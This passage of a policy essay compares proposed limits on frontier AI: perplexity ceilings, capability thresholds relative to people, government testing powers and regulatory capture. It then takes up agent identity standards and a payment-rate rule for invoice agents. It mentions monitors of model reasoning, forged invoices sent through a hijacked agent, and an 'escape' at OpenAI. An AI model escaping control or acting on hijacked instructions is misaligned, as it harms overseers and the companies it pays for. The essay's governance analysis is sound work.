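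The usual argument for stating a limit is that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down, and an unstated limit is harder to challenge. Critics can only disagree with a developer that calls its model "safe enough". If the developer says instead that the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 people is below one in 5,000, they can ask which assumptions produced the figure and compare it with the HSE's criteria, under which such an accident is intolerable above that frequency.

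The reply is right about openness but doesn't make the estimate any better. A published range would help more than a single figure. If a developer's experts put a risk between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, it would meet a limit of one in 100 and exceed a limit of one in a million, but it could fall on either side of one in 10,000. With that limit, the developer would have to run more tests or add a safeguard whose benefit doesn't depend on the estimate. An industry could also set numerical limits only where there is something to count, as the payment rules do, and use capability thresholds for rare catastrophes.

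### Pachocki's common limits on development

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a limit based on perplexity, which developers already measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen in training, and lower is better. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. OpenAI reports the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

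Pachocki favors this measure because, he argues, surprising new abilities mostly appear as models get better at prediction, even though nobody knows in advance which ones. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the company's figures.

| Loss on OpenAI's main test set | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
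| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone". One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Later limits would follow. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could make pretraining advance faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

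The essay doesn't specify the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling, and that the test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task. It also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering the loss. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, although each small reduction near that minimum should mean a larger increase in ability.

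The third weakness is probably the most serious for a binding limit. A developer that stopped pretraining just short of the ceiling could put all its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep making the model more dangerous. Pachocki proposes "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and the limit would depend heavily on what those are. A ceiling also reverses the usual incentive in benchmarks, because a developer would want its model to score badly. The developer could, for example, leave out training data that resembles the test. An independent body would need several secret test sets to catch this.

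Still, the measure has an advantage over limits on computing power, which developers can get around by training more efficiently. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity much better than computing power alone, though he or she was unsure it was exactly the right metric. OpenAI published the figures even though they showed rivals how far it had got, which is some evidence that the company takes the idea seriously.

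### Altman's evolving limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Beyond the risks of misuse and faulty training, they argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it.

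The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The essay suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. It says the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the models, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable.

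In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he didn't say which institution would decide or how anyone would measure the gap. A limit "relative to people" is particularly hard to measure once a model is better than its examiners. OpenAI also complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, a problem that shared limits are supposed to remedy. It says its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

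### Amodei's tests with power to block

Amodei wants the limits in law. His essay of the same day outlines legislation based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release. They also publish serious incidents.
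- A government agency, or a third party it approves, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model has to wait about 60 to 90 days before it can help improve its successors, and the agency can extend the wait.
- Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

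According to Quartz, the June version of Anthropic's proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Following that law wouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

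His June proposal put more weight on release. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that tests before a release would face time pressure and could easily be rushed. Models can also be misused or stolen before release. She preferred regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. The November principles partly meet this preference by adding assessments at the start of training and at the start of internal use.

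| Proposal | What would trigger a limit | Who would enforce it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers, by agreement | The first limit, the milestone and the date |
| Altman and Brockman | Capability relative to people | Not specified | How to measure it and who decides |
| Amodei | Tests, audits and levels of capability | A government authority | How much risk is unacceptable |

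Of the three proposals, only Amodei's has a clear means of enforcement. But the authority he proposes would still need a standard of acceptable risk. Without one, its power to block could become as unpredictable as the June export controls.

Some critics think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. National rules also have limited reach. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that when Amodei first called for slower development in September, Trump replied that it would let China catch up, and Beijing dismissed the appeals as "fearmongering".

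### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, calls compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction from August that models would wait in line for tests, China would win and the result would be "pure regulatory capture", meaning the regulator would serve the firms it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large developers can afford large legal teams and would write the rules to suit themselves.

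The timing adds to the suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are now just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and they are cheaper to run. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing "very suspicious", though she believes the companies also have genuine safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

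Fixed costs make part of this case persuasive. If tests and audits cost $25 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but a company would still have to pay the full cost once it grew past them. A regulator could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

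A limit on capability could let rivals four months behind catch up with the leaders, which would be a strange result if the limit were meant to protect incumbents. But the condition for passing the limit might favour closed models. Pachocki and Altman both want better monitoring first, and nobody can monitor every copy of a model that anyone can download. Open-weight developers could therefore remain below the limit permanently while closed ones moved past it. The risk might justify that, but the companies that would benefit shouldn't be the ones to decide whether it does.

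Kahn (2026), replying to Sacks in Fortune, points out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true of aviation, which grew enormously despite its limits. But aviation's growth doesn't show that any particular AI rule would be harmless, and aircraft manufacturing has few new entrants. The objection is strongest against limits that a few companies write in private, and much weaker against limits that a public body sets after hearing from those companies' competitors.

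### Designs that need both sides

A company can adopt many of the better designs, such as a sandbox for its agent or CaMeL's fixed plans, whatever its suppliers do. Agent identity, however, depends on the suppliers too. When a supplier's agent sends the invoice agent a request to change a bank account, the invoice agent has to verify which company the other agent represents, who authorised it and for what task. The supplier has to issue that proof in a form the invoice agent can check. If 30% of companies adopt a standard at random, only 9% of pairs of companies can use it, because both must have adopted it. At 80% adoption, 64% of pairs can.

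The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. In a related concept paper, NIST asked how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The initiative is voluntary and doesn't limit how much risk a company may accept.

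*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2026, proposes verifying agents and limiting what they can do mostly with existing standards. It treats an agent as a running piece of software with its own identifier. The agent proves its identity with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent key, then gets an access token through OAuth, the system that already lets people give one app limited access to another. The supplier's agent could have a token that identifies the employee it acts for and allows it to send invoices but not change account details. The invoice agent's software would reject any other request before the model read it.

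An IETF draft is only a proposal, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it or the IETF adopts it. The design also verifies only who sent a message, not whether its contents are true, so an attacker who hijacks the supplier's agent can send forged invoices with a valid token. But the attacker couldn't use the token to change the bank account, and the token's record would help investigators find where the attack began, which would make it easier to hold the right company liable.

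Shared standards can also make stricter limits practical. For example, a regulator would struggle to require companies to identify every AI agent that contacts them while most agents have no recognised way to identify themselves.

### What a useful discussion would contain

An industry meeting would be more likely to produce a limit, rather than another list of principles, if the participants brought data on incidents and near misses, along with the total number of actions their AI systems had taken. Without that total, they couldn't tell whether ten harmful payments came from 1,000 payments or ten million. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. AI developers would need similar protection, because one that admitted an escape like the one at OpenAI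 might otherwise give evidence to people suing it. The protection shouldn't allow developers to conceal harm from its victims.

Participants would also need curves showing how security trades off against usefulness in each competing design. Companies usually publish results for one setting, which they choose themselves, and an independent test can give very different results, as it did for Anthropic's reviewer. An outside laboratory could test each design at several settings, on the same tasks and against attackers who adapt, and publish the harm prevented, the work blocked and the computing used. If one design did better than another at every setting, participants could reject the worse one without agreeing on a level of risk.

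People who bear the harm need a real part in the decision, because they value the same incident differently than the company does. In the customer records example, confinement was best for the company and strict approval was better for outsiders. Customers, suppliers and companies such as Hugging Face could argue for strict approval, or for dividing the records, which suited everyone better than either. They would need to see the technical evidence and have money to hire their own experts. Smaller developers and open-weight developers should also take part, since the rules could exclude them from the market.

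Competition law limits what these participants can agree among themselves. In 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, after estimating that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs. In 2021, it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. A shared minimum for security resembles the washing-machine agreement, but a promise not to build models beyond a certain capability restricts technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, even though its purpose is very different. Developers would be legally safer asking a public authority to set such a limit.

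Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on ordinary technical standards normally causes no competition problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and the standard is available on fair terms. Participants should still not discuss prices, customers or release dates.

Any limit also needs a review date, because a test that is difficult today may be trivial in a year. If the limit lapses on that date unless everyone renews it, a company that dislikes it can end it by delaying the renewal. If it continues until a regulator replaces it, an outdated limit can protect incumbents for years. A reasonable compromise would keep the limit in force for a short fixed period after the review date and require the regulator to publish a decision during that period. A serious incident or a major new capability should bring the review forward.

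### The payment rule applied to invoice agents

Suppose a regulator lets companies' AI agents pay invoices without human approval, on the same terms that apply to cards. A payment counts as harmful if it was unauthorised, went to the wrong account or was for the wrong amount. Suppose also that one company's agents pay 60,000 invoices a quarter, worth €12 million in total.

| Quarter | Harmful payments | Share of value | Result |
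|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6,000 | 0.05% | Agents may pay up to €250 without approval |
| 2, after a model upgrade | €9,600 | 0.08% | The company reports the breach but keeps the €250 limit |
| 3 | €8,400 | 0.07% | Second breach in a row, so the limit falls to €100 |
| 4, with a new purchase-order check | €4,800 | 0.04% | The limit returns to €250 |

The rule's rate restricts average losses, and its €250 limit restricts what any one payment can cost. A hijacked agent could still make many small payments, so the company also needs a daily limit. The regulator only has to check the counts, without predicting anything or approving each new model. If it copied the card rules on liability, a company that skipped approval for a payment would also have to repay any outsider who lost money.

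Suppose 20,000 of the payments fall between €100 and €250. When the limit drops, people have to approve them, which takes 333 hours a quarter at one minute each, or about €13,300 at €40 an hour. This is more than the total value of the quarter's harmful payments, so the lower limit would cost more than it could save by catching them. But the cost also acts as a penalty, giving the company a reason to spend up to €13,300 a quarter on keeping its rate down.

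The approvals would also be unreliable. A cardholder confirms a few purchases a week and knows whether they made them, but the company's staff would have to approve more than 300 payments a day, enough to cause approval fatigue even if six people shared the work. A better fallback would restrict the agents to payments that match a purchase order and go to the account in the vendor record.

Any measured limit is hard to apply to small companies. A company with 600 payments a quarter and the same underlying rate would have no harmful payments in about three out of every four quarters. A single harmful payment of average size would put its rate at 0.17%, above every limit in the table. The regulator could instead measure the rate for an agent product across all its customers, so that 100 such companies together supplied as much data as the large one. Even then, 30 harmful payments in a quarter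 are consistent with a true average of about 20 to 43, so the regulator would have good reason to wait for a second bad quarter before imposing the penalty.

The rule also rewards companies that don't look for mistakes. Suppliers will complain if they aren't paid, but they may not if they are paid twice, and nobody outside the company will notice an unauthorised renewal. An auditor could slip 200 false invoices into the agents' work each quarter and count how many they tried to pay, with the bank set to block the payments. This would give a separate measure of the agents' resistance to false invoices, which the company couldn't improve by ignoring mistakes.

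This model works only for harms that are frequent, countable and mostly recoverable. To prevent a harm that doesn't fit, such as a leak of the suppliers' bank details, the regulator would have to set limits on the agent's access in advance.
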